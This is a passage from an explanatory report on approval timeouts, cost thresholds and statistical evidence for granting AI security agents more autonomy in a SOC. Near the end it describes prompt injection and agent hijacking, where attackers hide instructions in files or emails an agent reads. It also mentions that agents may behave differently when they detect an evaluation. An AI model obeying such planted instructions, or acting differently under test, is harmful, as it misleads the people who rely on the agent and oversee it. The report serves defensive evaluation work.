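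Many malware removals may have expired unnoticed under Microsoft's seven-day rule. The rule applied to customers whose settings required approval for every file, which was the default for many older accounts. Everywan's *Defender switches off the investigate button* (2026) suggests that some of these customers may have let proposed removals expire for years, but Everywan sells managed security and gives no count. In September 2026, Microsoft (2026) merged Defender's automated investigations into its antivirus protection, which responds automatically. Microsoft's notice does not mention pending approvals. Defender for Office 365, which protects email, still requires approval before it deletes suspicious messages, and those requests expire after a week.

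A customer can also create the wrong default by accident. In Elastic's workflows, a refusal counts as completing the approval step, so the workflow continues unless its author has added a check for the answer. Without that check, it could isolate a computer after an analyst has refused. Google's security product needs similar care. *Creating a Playbook with Approval Links and Timeout Handling*, posted by a Google employee as f3rz (2025), explains how to make a playbook continue after a request expires. The step that follows determines whether the playbook acts or waits. A company should therefore test approval, refusal and silence on a spare machine.

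### How fast attackers move

Many of these deadlines are long compared with a fast attack. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that the average "breakout time" in criminal intrusions fell to 29 minutes in 2025 and the fastest was 27 seconds. Breakout time runs from the attacker's first access to the first move onto another system, so it starts before the alert. If detection and investigation take 15 minutes, an average attacker breaks out 14 minutes after the agent sends its request. Splunk's first round for a high-severity event and the default approval time in Kaspersky's *Configuring manual approval of response actions* are both 60 minutes.

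Some attackers steal data even sooner. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) describes one intrusion in which data theft began within four minutes of the first access. An approval process that depends on waking somebody can't be expected to stop theft that fast.

Some criminals specialize in breaking in and then pass their access to another group, which may install ransomware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response business, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, so the figure measures how quickly the second group gets access, not how quickly it does damage. Such hand-offs appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers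 are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Other attacks are slow. Mandiant found that the median time an intruder went undetected rose from 11 days to 14, largely because of long-term espionage and North Korean IT workers who had got jobs under false pretences. In the Capita breach, the attackers deployed ransomware nine days after the first alert. An hour's delay does much less harm in such cases, so a single deadline for all alerts will be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

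The best default depends heavily on how long SOC staff take to approve a containment. Comparable figures are hard to find, so a company has to measure this delay itself.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

At the deadline, the company can compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of waiting. Let $p$ be the probability that the alert is a real attack, $C$ the cost of a wrongful action, and $D$ the loss if a real attack continues until somebody finally answers. Acting costs $(1-p)C$ on average, and waiting costs $pD$. Acting is therefore better when

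$$p > \frac{C}{C+D}$$

Suppose that wrongly isolating a laptop costs \$500 in lost work and that waiting during a real attack costs \$10,000. The agent should isolate the laptop if the probability of an attack is above 500 / 10,500, or 4.8%. For a production server, where the same two costs are \$400,000 and \$600,000, the threshold is 40%. If there is a 20% chance of an attack, the agent should isolate the laptop and leave the server connected.

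The laptop threshold is low enough to allow many wrongful isolations. If the agent isolates 20 laptops that each have a 5% chance of being under attack, about 19 of the isolations will be wrongful. Those 19 cost \$9,500, and the correct one prevents a loss of \$10,000, so the rule still favors acting. But employees who keep losing their connections may start looking for ways around the security software, and the \$500 estimate for each wrongful isolation doesn't include that risk.

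The company should estimate $p$ from the judged results of its trials, not from the agent's stated confidence. In the shadow-mode example, 57% of the agent's laptop isolations and 10% of its account lockouts were right. Those figures may not hold for unanswered requests, which are more likely to arrive at night, when both attacks and legitimate activity can look different.

$D$ also depends on how soon somebody will answer. If an analyst will almost certainly respond within a minute and the wait would cost only \$5, the threshold for the same laptop rises to 99%, so the agent should wait unless it is nearly certain.

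### When a deadline makes sense

The rule tells the company what to do at the deadline, but not when the deadline should be. To work that out, suppose people answer at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per minute, so the average wait is $1/\lambda$ minutes. A real attack costs $d$ dollars a minute until someone contains it. If the agent acts after $T$ minutes of silence, the expected cost is

$$\text{Cost}(T) = \frac{p\,d}{\lambda} + e^{-\lambda T}\left[(1-p)\,C - \frac{p\,d}{\lambda}\right]$$

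The term $e^{-\lambda T}$ is the probability that nobody has answered by time $T$. It falls from 1 towards 0 as the timeout gets longer. If the bracket is negative, the cost rises with $T$, and the agent should act at once. If the bracket is positive, the cost keeps falling, and the agent should wait for as long as it takes. Acting at once is better when

$$p\,d > (1-p)\,C\,\lambda$$

The left side is the expected damage from waiting another minute. The right side is the benefit of that minute, which is the chance that somebody answers and prevents a wrongful action, multiplied by its cost. Neither side changes as time passes, so if waiting is right at the start, it is still right 15 minutes later. (This is the earlier threshold with $D = d/\lambda$.)

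Under these assumptions, no finite timeout is better than both acting at once and waiting indefinitely. A finite timeout is worth using only if answers become less likely as the silence continues, or if the damage accelerates.

An approval request often becomes less likely to be answered the longer it waits. Suppose someone is on duty 80% of the time and answers in ten minutes on average, and that the rest of the time nobody will see the request for hours. After 15 minutes without an answer, the chance that nobody is on duty has risen from 20% to about 53%.

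Now take a request with $p = 0.9$ and $C$ = \$20,000. While the average answer time is ten minutes, acting at once is better only if the attack costs more than \$222 a minute. If the expected further wait after 15 silent minutes is four hours, \$9.26 a minute is enough. For any attack between those two figures, the agent should wait 15 minutes and then act. At \$50 a minute, the three policies compare as follows:

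| Policy | Expected cost per request |
|---|---|
| Act at once | \$2,000 |
| Act after 15 minutes of silence | About \$800 |
| Wait until somebody answers | About \$2,760 |

The timeout does better because someone answers within 15 minutes about 78% of the time, and the agent avoids a long wait when nobody does.

A deadline also makes sense when damage accelerates, but it has to come before the attacker moves from the laptop to other machines. After that, the damage per minute may be much higher, and isolating the laptop no longer stops the attack. A company that expects a breakout 14 minutes after the request gains little by isolating the laptop at minute 15.

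The calculation assumes that containment stops all further damage and costs nothing when the attack is real. It also assumes that people respond equally quickly to real attacks and false alarms, and that their answers are correct. The last assumption makes waiting look better than it is. In Bono's phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict accepted 54% of its planted false positives. If approvers accepted wrongful isolations at that rate, waiting for their answers would prevent fewer than half of those isolations, and the \$222 threshold would fall to about \$102. It would fall further if approvers also rejected some necessary isolations. That trial involved emails, so a company should replace the 54% with the rate at which its own approvers accept planted errors.

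A company can calculate the answer rate from its approval log, as long as it includes the unanswered requests. Suppose it sends 100 requests with a 15-minute deadline. People answer 78, and the 100 requests are open for a total of 777 minutes. The rate is 78/777, or about 0.1 answers per minute, which means an average wait of ten minutes. Averaging only the 78 answered requests would give about 5.7 minutes, because it would leave out the longest waits. Calculating a separate rate for each five-minute period would show whether answers become less likely the longer a request stays open.

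### Night shifts, floods and false evidence

The same action class can need different defaults at different hours. At \$50 a minute, with $p$ and $C$ as before, waiting for an on-call analyst who answers in ten minutes on average costs \$450 per request. If nobody will see the request for four hours, waiting costs \$10,800. Acting at once costs \$2,000 in either case, so the agent should wait when an analyst is available and act immediately otherwise. Paying someone to be on call would save \$1,550 per request compared with acting at once, which the company should weigh against the cost of the extra shift.

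A mistaken action can also do more or less harm at night than during the day. Isolating a sleeping employee's laptop may do no harm until morning, but isolating a server that processes orders overnight could be worse than doing it during the day, because nobody is there to notice and reverse the mistake.

Approval requests can time out even in a staffed SOC if too many arrive at once. In the ransomware example from the laptop entry, the agent reaches its limit of five isolations and has to ask about the other 35 laptops. An analyst who needs two minutes for each request can answer seven before a 15-minute deadline, which leaves 28 to the default. A default to act would isolate those 28 laptops and make the rate limit useless, while a default to wait would leave them exposed to the ransomware.

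One solution is to combine the 35 requests into one question and send it to several people. The analyst who responds can then check what the alerts have in common, which helps distinguish a spreading attack from a broken detection. Some software makes this hard. *Bulk Resolution for Playbook Prompts?*, a post by PistolShrimp on Splunk's user forum, describes related events that needed a single answer but left many separate prompts open. If nobody answers the combined question, the rate limit should still apply, so the agent isolates at most five more laptops an hour, which is far too slow for ransomware. A company that would rather risk disconnecting everyone can raise the limit in advance, but it should not let the timeout raise it by accident.

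Everywan describes a related limit in Defender for Endpoint as of August 2026. An automated investigation needed approval to expand to ten or more devices. A widespread attack needs the fastest response, but a faulty detection does the most damage when it affects many machines.

Attackers can exploit either default once they know it. If the agent waits by default, they can attack at night or set off dozens of decoy alerts so that the important request expires. If it acts by default, they can fabricate evidence to make it do the damage, for example by entering wrong passwords for hundreds of employees so that the agent locks their accounts. The cost threshold doesn't account for this because it assumes $p$ is fixed for each alert. Once attackers know which alerts lead to a lockout, they can trigger more of them, which lowers the share of those alerts that justify a lockout.

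An LLM-based agent can also be misled by text that the attacker wrote, such as a file name or an email. CrowdStrike reports that attackers injected malicious prompts into generative AI tools at more than 90 organizations. It does not say how many of those tools were security agents, but the technique could make a false alarm look convincing or a real attack look harmless.

If the agent is set to act when nobody answers, the evidence it requires should include at least one source that the suspect computer or account can't alter, such as records from separate network equipment. Instead of disabling an account, the agent could require the user to sign in again. This stops many uses of a stolen session and takes a legitimate user about a minute.

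Attackers may also tamper with the answer. Trend Micro's managed service lets customers approve or reject requests from an email, so an intruder who controls an approver's mailbox might be able to reject a containment request. Splunk warns against using unauthenticated prompts to approve quarantining a computer and recommends short response times for prompts sent outside its software. A company that needs a long deadline should require approvers to sign in.

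### Containing first and confirming later

Temporary containment partly avoids the choice between acting and waiting. The agent isolates the laptop immediately and asks an analyst to confirm. If the analyst confirms, the laptop stays isolated. If the analyst rejects the isolation or nobody answers by a set time, the software reconnects the laptop.

This changes the calculation because a mistake now lasts only until somebody answers. Let $c$ be the cost per minute of a wrongful isolation. If an analyst's answer can end either mistake immediately, an uncontained attack and a wrongful isolation would last equally long on average. The answer rate cancels out, and containing first is better when

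$$p\,d > (1-p)\,c$$

Suppose the \$20,000 in the earlier example came from 200 minutes of lost work at \$100 a minute. With $p = 0.9$, temporary containment is worthwhile if the attack costs more than \$11.11 a minute. The threshold is \$222 a minute for an isolation that the analyst could not reverse. The company also no longer needs to predict how quickly someone will answer.

The advantage is smaller if the action does harm that reconnecting can't repair. If isolating the laptop also ruined a payroll run and cost \$10,000 at once, the threshold would rise to about \$122 a minute, assuming an average answer time of ten minutes. Temporary containment therefore suits a laptop better than a database server in the middle of a transaction, and it doesn't work for deleting a file that has no backup.

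The expiry is another default, which reconnects the laptop if nobody answers. This puts an infected laptop back on the network and may help an attacker who has noticed the isolation and is ready to move quickly. If the probability of an attack and both costs per minute stay the same, an isolation that was worthwhile at the start is still worthwhile four hours later, so it should not expire. Expiry makes sense if the isolation becomes more expensive, as when the employee arrives for work, or if further investigation shows that an attack is less likely.

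With the four-hour expiry in the laptop entry, a machine isolated at 02:00 would be reconnected at 06:00. A company whose analysts start at 08:00 could extend night-time isolations until 09:00, giving them an hour to review the cases while few employees are waiting. If they haven't answered by then, the software could limit the laptop to email and a few essential services until someone decides.

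## How many correct decisions are enough

A company doesn't know the agent's true error rate, although the cost comparisons for unanswered requests treated it as known. The company sees only the agent's trial results, and a mediocre agent can produce a short run of good decisions. To set a promotion gate, the company has to decide what error rate it will accept, then work out how many cases would show that the agent stays below it.

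### From a monthly budget to an error rate

An error budget is the number of mistakes a company will tolerate in a given period. People usually find it easier to choose than an error rate. The head of workplace IT may have no view on whether a 1% error rate is acceptable, but she can say whether her staff could cope with two wrongly isolated laptops a month.

The company converts the budget into an error rate by dividing it by the number of actions. If the agent isolates 200 laptops a month, a budget of two wrongful isolations allows an error rate of 1%. If it isolates 2,000, the same budget allows only 0.1%, and a 1% rate would mean twenty wrongful isolations a month. An agent that stayed within its budget last year can therefore exceed it this year just because the company has grown.

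The budget is an average. An agent that averages two wrongful isolations a month will make five or more in about one month out of 19, so a single bad month doesn't prove that it has become worse.

Missed actions need a separate limit because their rate is measured as a share of real attacks. If ten attacks a month require isolating a laptop and the company will tolerate one miss every six months, the agent may miss at most one attack in 60, or 1.7%.

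The log also has to separate the two kinds of error. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies logs that record each failure of a self-driving car's software but not its type. It finds that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. In one of its invented examples, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two false alarms and two misses. A log that recorded only "four failures" would look the same if all four were misses.

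### What a clean record supports

An agent with a true error rate of 1% has a 99% chance of getting one case right and a $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, chance of getting 300 right in a row. If the company sees 300 cases without an error, either the agent's error rate is below 1% or the agent had a lucky run that would happen only about one time in 20 at a 1% error rate. Statisticians call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate.

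For any number $n$ of independent clean cases, the bound is the rate $p$ at which a clean record would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, rounded up from 2.996. About 300 clean cases support a claim that the error rate is at most 1%, and about 3,000 support a claim of at most 0.1%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the same rule to a target of one failure in a billion, which would take roughly three billion clean runs.

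The 95% describes how reliable the test is. If a company tested many agents that all had an error rate of exactly 1%, about 5% of them would pass. The 95% is not the chance that an agent which passed is good, since that also depends on how good the agents were to begin with.

The rule also means that the trial must be long enough for an agent with the highest tolerated error rate to make about three errors. If the limit is two wrongful isolations a month, the trial takes a month and a half, whether the agent proposes 200 or 2,000 isolations a month. If the limit is one a year, the trial takes three years.

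Rare actions are therefore hard to test. A class of action that occurs twice a week takes almost three years to produce 300 cases, and the company will probably have replaced the model long before then.

One error doesn't have to end the trial, but it makes the trial longer. The table uses the exact method for counting errors, known as Clopper–Pearson:

| Errors | Cases needed to support "at most 1%" | Observed error rate |
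|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0% |
| 1 | 473 | 0.21% |
| 2 | 628 | 0.32% |
| 3 | 773 | 0.39% |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which uses this method to certify software controllers, notes that the required number of cases grows rapidly as the observed rate approaches the limit. Accepting less confidence shortens the trial. At 90% confidence, 230 clean cases are enough for a 1% limit, but an agent at that limit would be twice as likely to pass.

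Requiring a perfect record also rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. Even an agent with a 0.1% error rate fails about a quarter of the time. A trial of 773 cases that allows three errors would pass the 0.5% agent 46% of the time and the 0.1% agent 99% of the time, with no more risk of passing an agent whose error rate is 1%.

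A small trial that includes an error is weaker evidence of reliability than its observed error rate suggests. If 39 of 40 recommendations are correct, the observed error rate is 2.5%, but the exact upper bound is about 11%. A common shortcut based on the bell curve would give an upper bound of 6.6%, and if there were no errors it would give 0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against that shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

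A promotion gate should therefore apply to the lower bound on the agent's reliability. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for deciding whether an agent is ready for a particular job, in which the agent qualifies only if this bound reaches the target. If a company required 95% accuracy, the agent with 39 correct recommendations out of 40 would not qualify, because it scored 97.5% but its true accuracy could be as low as 89%.

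### A perfect score on eleven attacks

In Bono's phishing trial, the agent classified all 93 emails correctly, but only 11 were malicious, and only those could reveal a missed attack. With no misses in 11 emails, the agent's true miss rate could still be as high as 24%, at 95% confidence. (The 3/n rule gives 27%, but it is less accurate below about 30 cases.) The agent also raised no false alarms on the 82 harmless emails, which puts its false alarm rate at no more than 3.6% at the same confidence level.

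That perfect score is consistent with the recall of about 80% that Microsoft measured on large random samples, because an agent with 80% recall has about a 9% chance of catching all 11 malicious emails. Someone who saw only the small test could have concluded that the agent never missed one.

A SOC could easily make this mistake with a much larger trial. If 10,000 alerts include 11 real attacks and the agent catches all 11, its true miss rate could still be 24%. A trial report should give both the total number of cases and the number that could have exposed each kind of error.

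### Alerts that arrive in groups

These bounds assume that the cases are independent, meaning that getting one right doesn't make the next one easier. Alerts from the same attack campaign often break this assumption because they involve the same files and addresses. If a campaign produces ten alerts and the agent recognizes the first, it will probably recognize the other nine.

A standard correction divides the number of cases by the "design effect". With $m$ cases in each group and a correlation of $r$ between results in the same group, the effective number is

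$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

For 300 alerts from 30 campaigns of ten, with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 300 / 5.5, or about 55 independent cases. If all 300 decisions are right, the upper bound is about 5% instead of 1%. With no correlation the alerts would count as 300 cases, and with perfect correlation as 30.

A trial without errors can't show whether errors come in clusters, so the company has to assume a value for the correlation. A cautious choice is to count each campaign as one case. This gives 30 cases without a mistake, and an upper bound of about 10% on the share of campaigns in which the agent makes one. Chatrath and colleagues similarly count by patient, customer or site when cases belong together.

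Running the agent repeatedly on the same alert adds even less. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty. If a test has $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + v/N}{M}$$

Here $\tau^2$ measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks, and $v$ is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs reduce only $v/N$. If an agent always succeeds on 27 of 30 alerts and always fails on the other three, $v$ is zero, and running each alert ten times gives 300 results with no more information than the original 30. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing language models, cites Miller's finding that error bars that account for repeated runs can be more than three times as wide as the ones people usually report.

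Like campaigns, changes in the data can cause clustered errors. One change, such as the new file format in the kidney trial, can affect every decision at once. Three thousand alerts from one quiet month, with no software updates, may include no such change, so a trial that spreads the same number of alerts over several months is more informative.

### When an attacker chooses the cases

An error rate describes an agent's performance on a particular mix of cases, and an attacker can change the mix. Suppose the agent wrongly trusts any program that carries the name of a certain backup product, and that this causes an error in one case out of 10,000. The agent then has about a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error, which would support the claim that its error rate is at most 0.1%. An attacker who discovers the weakness can use that name every time, and the agent will miss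 every one of those attacks. The 0.1% bound was correct for the mix in the trial but doesn't apply to this attacker.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme situation in which the chance of failure can change arbitrarily from one case to the next. Past cases then provide no information about the next one, and no statistical method can determine when to stop testing. Most attackers have less freedom to change the chance of failure, because they have limited time and don't know exactly how the agent works. But a company can't calculate from its own alerts how much freedom attackers have.

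Adversarial testing deals with this more directly. Testers look for inputs that mislead the agent and adapt to its responses. NIST's AI testing center, CAISI, studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. When CAISI developed new attacks specifically for the upgraded model, the attacks' measured success rate rose dramatically. A company that tested its new agent only with last year's attacks could similarly overestimate the agent's resistance to hijacking.

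More testers think of more kinds of attacks. CAISI also analyzed a public competition in which participants developed hijacking attacks against 13 leading models. NIST argues that such contests are a better guide to how defenses will perform against real attackers.

The results need a different interpretation from those of a shadow trial. A tester who succeeds with one of 500 wordings has a success rate of 0.2%, but has also found an attack that may work repeatedly. If nobody succeeds, the company has learned only that these testers, with their skills and time, did not find a weakness. It should record the effort, for example "four testers, two weeks, full access to the agent's instructions", because the result cannot validly be converted into an error rate.

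The company also needs limits that work even if the agent is always wrong. The laptop entry's limit of five isolations an hour caps the damage from a successful deception, whatever the agent's past record. A rate limit can't prevent missed attacks, so the company has to rely on other defenses and on people who review some of the alerts the agent closed.

### When there are too few cases

For a class that occurs twice a week, the company can wait three years or supplement its live cases in some other way. Each alternative depends on an assumption:

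| Option | Main assumption |
|---|---|
| Pool similar action classes | The agent makes mistakes about equally often in each |
| Replay old cases | Future cases will resemble the old ones, and the replay reveals nothing that people learned later |
| Seed attacks | The imitations are as hard to recognize as real attacks, and the company knows how common each kind is |
| Add prior evidence by a Bayesian method | The company can justify its starting belief |
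| Grant less authority | The permitted cases resemble the tested ones |

The simplest approach is to pool classes of devices. If an agent has isolated 150 office laptops and 150 meeting-room computers without a mistake, each class alone supports the claim that the error rate is at most 2%, and together they support at most 1%. But the pooled figure is an average, and all the errors could occur in one class.

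Partial pooling is a compromise. A statistical model estimates each class separately, then moves the estimates towards the group's average, especially for classes with few cases. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) reports that this gives more stable estimates than full pooling or no pooling, particularly when sample sizes are uneven. But the estimate for a class with four cases comes mostly from the other classes, which would be dangerous if the four are servers and the rest are laptops.

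*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) describes a method for tasks that share a measurement process, such as one automated judge for all of them and one procedure for collecting true answers. The method uses what the tasks have in common to make the estimates more precise, but they remain valid even if the tasks turn out to be unlike each other.

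Replaying many old cases can't make up for having the wrong mix, and additional old evidence adds less and less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much a self-driving car's record in one setting adds to 200 failure-free scenarios in a new one. Confidence in the car's safety was 0.844 without the earlier record and about 0.899 with 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting. Beyond that, it leveled off because the assessor's starting assumptions capped it.

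If the company seeds 60 account thefts and the agent catches them all, the result supports a miss rate of at most 5% for thefts of that kind. If the company seeds several kinds of attack, it has to weight the results by how common each kind is in practice. Suppose the agent catches all 50 sign-ins with stolen passwords but misses ten of 50 malicious mail-forwarding rules. Its miss rate in the test is 10%. The expected miss rate is 2% if 90% of real attacks are sign-ins with stolen passwords, and 18% if 90% are malicious forwarding rules. Li and colleagues' method can handle such oversampling only if the tester knows how the test mix differs from the real one.

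A Bayesian method starts from what the company already believes and updates it with each case. Suppose earlier tests justify an 80% chance that the agent's error rate is 0.1% and a 20% chance that it is 5%. After 40 clean cases, the chance that the rate is 0.1% rises to 97%. Without a starting belief, the same 40 cases support only the claim that the rate is at most 7%, so most of the extra confidence comes from what the company believed before the trial.

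Small doubts about a system's reliability also matter more than they seem to. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) considered a system whose failure rate is 90% likely to be one in ten million uses and 10% likely to be one in a hundred. The overall chance of failure per use is about one in a thousand, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the higher rate is the true one.

Conservative Bayesian inference makes the starting belief easier to defend. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor states only what the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest. In the example, the company may be able to defend the 80% but have no idea how bad the agent is otherwise. The worst case is an error rate of about 2.75%, not 5%, because an agent with that rate would still produce 40 clean cases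 a third of the time. The chance of an error in the next case is then 0.31%, compared with 0.26% under the original belief.

The last option is to give the agent less to do. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose limiting the scale of a rollout to contain the risk, then using safe operation as evidence for extending it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. A regulator can't obtain enough evidence to cover a new aircraft type's whole lifetime, but may have enough to cover the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. Their operation during that time then provides evidence for the next six months.

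To calculate how many actions an agent may take without asking, a SOC can divide the number of errors it will tolerate by the upper bound on the agent's error rate. Suppose the company will tolerate one wrongful account lockout a quarter and sees two cases a week, or about 26 a quarter. After 60 cases without an error, which take about seven months, the upper bound is 5%, so the agent may disable 20 accounts a quarter without asking and has to ask about the rest. After 78 cases without an error, or nine months, it can handle them all.

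Granting less authority is usually the best choice for rare actions with serious consequences. It still relies on future cases resembling the tested ones, but if they don't, the cap limits how many mistakes the agent can make. The other options let the company grant full authority based on assumptions it can't check with a handful of live cases.

### Checking the results more than once

A company that keeps checking the results and stops the trial when they are favorable will be more confident in the agent than it should be. Suppose it requires 300 correct decisions in a row and restarts the count after every error. Any agent that is sometimes right will eventually pass if the trial continues long enough. An agent with a 1% error rate has only a 4.9% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it will pass after about 1,940 cases on average, which takes less than ten months at 200 cases a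 month.

Restarting is legitimate when someone has fixed a real fault, but if the fixes make no difference, each restart is another chance to pass by luck. Over five attempts at 300 cases, an agent whose error rate stays at 1% has a 22% chance of passing at least once. The company should report how many attempts it made. Chatrath and colleagues also forbid adjusting an agent's oversight rules in response to the final test and then scoring those rules on the same cases, so any change requires new cases.

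Counting every error from the start reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a company checks at all four points in the earlier table and promotes the agent the first time it passes, an agent with a 1% error rate will be promoted about 11% of the time, although the risk at each check alone is only 5%.

The simplest remedy is to choose the number of cases in advance and make the decision only then. If the company wants to look earlier, it can use an "anytime-valid" bound, which stays correct however often someone checks it. Li and colleagues explain such bounds as a betting game. A gambler starts with \$1 and bets that the agent's error rate is below a limit $u$. Each case multiplies the gambler's money by

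$$1 + \lambda\,(u - x)$$

where $x$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate equals $u$, the gambler breaks even on average, and if it is higher, the gambler tends to lose. The chance of ever turning \$1 into \$20 is therefore at most one in 20. The company can look after every case and promote the agent as soon as the money reaches \$20.

With a limit of 1% and $\lambda = 1$, a clean case multiplies the money by 1.01, and 302 clean cases are enough. But one error loses 99% of the money, and winning it back takes another 463 clean cases. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the agent needs 601 clean cases, and each error adds only 137 more. Li and colleagues avoid choosing a single bet size by averaging over many. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* estimates that bounds of this type increase the required number of cases by only a small factor.

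Li and colleagues designed a method for the harder question of how likely the next case is to reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. They tested it on records of real sessions with coding agents. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions with trusted labels to certify that this chance was below 10%. When a cheap automated judge did most of the labeling, the number of trusted labels fell to 896, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943. That tradeoff might suit a SOC with plenty of alerts and few senior analysts.

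Testing many action classes, like checking many times, raises the chance that one passes by luck. If a company tests 20 classes at 95% confidence and the agent's error rate is exactly at the limit in all of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Raising the confidence level for each class to 99.75% lowers that chance to about 5%, but with a 1% limit, each class then needs about 600 clean cases instead of about 300.

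## What evidence organizations accept before widening authority

Organizations that publish material about giving agents more authority seldom report how many cases an agent handled. Some of this material is proposed rules, which companies may not follow. Vendors choose which performance figures to publish. Adopters know what happens in their own SOCs, but their accounts usually reach the public through a vendor's case study or a vendor-funded survey.

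### Proposed rules

*The Agentic Trust Framework*, published by the Cloud Security Alliance in February 2026, is unusually specific. It covers all kinds of agents and names four levels of authority after human jobs.

| Level | What the agent may do | Conditions for promotion to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data and report what it finds | Two weeks; no accuracy threshold |
| Junior | Recommend actions, each of which a person must approve | Four weeks; people accept more than 95% of its recommendations |
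| Senior | Carry out approved types of action and notify people | Eight weeks; more than 99% accuracy |
| Principal | Act on its own within a domain and escalate unusual cases | None, as this is the highest level |

An agent must pass five gates for every promotion, covering performance, security tests, business value, the incident record and formal approval. A single critical incident blocks any promotion. The security team must approve promotion to Senior but not to Junior, and a risk committee must approve promotion to Principal. Promotion to Senior requires a penetration test, but adversarial testing is compulsory only for promotion to Principal. An agent could therefore start isolating laptops on its own before anyone has tested whether an attacker can mislead it.

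The gates set minimum periods but no minimum number of cases. An agent that proposes two account lockouts a week makes eight proposals in four weeks. If analysts accept all eight, it passes, yet its true error rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence. In the next eight weeks it handles 16 more. One mistake would put it below 99%, but an agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 44% chance of making no mistakes in 16 cases. To show with 95% confidence that the agent meets the two thresholds, the company would need 59 cases without a mistake for the first and about 300 for the second.

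The framework also treats acceptance and accuracy as the same thing. In its description of the Junior level, 95% is the share of recommendations that people accept, but its table of gates labels the same figure "accuracy". An inaccurate agent could therefore pass this gate if its approvers are inattentive.

The gates also don't separate wrongful actions from missed ones. If the percentage covers only the actions an agent recommended, it leaves out the attacks the agent missed. If it covers every alert, an agent can score well by doing nothing, like the idle agent in the shadow-mode example. A single percentage for the whole agent can also hide poor results in one action class, such as account lockouts.

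The incident record is weak evidence over such short periods, because an agent that averages one critical incident a year has an 86% chance of getting through eight weeks without one. The Intern stage also provides less evidence than shadow mode. The agent reports what it sees but doesn't recommend actions, so when it becomes a Junior, nobody knows which actions it would have chosen.

A company could keep the four levels and fix most of these problems by applying the thresholds to each action class separately, setting different limits for wrongful and missed actions, and requiring the lower confidence bound to reach the target.

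MassiveScale.AI, which offers training and certification in the framework, hosts the full specification in a public repository, where companies can check for the current version. *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance released in June for open peer review, keeps the same four levels. According to *Agentic Trust*, a summary of the framework, the framework also sets a minimum of seven days or 1,000 operations for establishing an agent's normal behavior. This minimum applies to monitoring rather than promotion, and an agent could meet it by running for a week in which little happened.

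The association illustrates the framework's use with an unnamed healthcare IT team. After an automated workflow with excessive permissions nearly caused an incident, the team gave a new agent read-only access for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for another four weeks. Staff approved more than 95% of the proposals without changing them. The account omits how many proposals there were and whether any approved ones later proved wrong, and it ends before the agent acts on its own.

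Filar (2026), in *Trust, Then Autonomy*, sets no thresholds at all. Sublime Security, which sells email security software, uses his framework to evaluate every model and agent it releases. It has five levels of autonomy and a separate ladder for the evidence behind them:

- Crawl: the vendor has demonstrations but no way to compare versions.
- Walk: the vendor has defined benchmarks and a method that others can repeat.
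- Run: the vendor can show performance over several months, compared with human analysts.

Filar argues that the customer grants autonomy and should do so only on evidence from its own environment, because test environments don't reproduce the variety of real attacks. He also lists questions for buyers, such as how much damage a wrong decision at 3 a.m. could do and how to undo it.

Without thresholds for widening authority, two companies could look at the same record and reach opposite decisions. Before granting the highest level of authority, a customer also needs separate results for the version of the agent it will use. If performance has improved for months, the vendor has probably changed the agent, so the early results come from a version that no longer exists.

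Guidance from ASD's ACSC and its partners, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, is more restrictive. The agencies tell organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. The agencies recommend expanding autonomy gradually but make no exception to the approval rule for agents with a good record.

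The agencies are cautious partly because they don't think current evaluation methods are reliable enough. They warn that small changes in wording can alter the results, that tests only partly reflect real conditions, and that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Shadow mode reduces the last problem because the agent works on live alerts, although a simulated "isolate" command could still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

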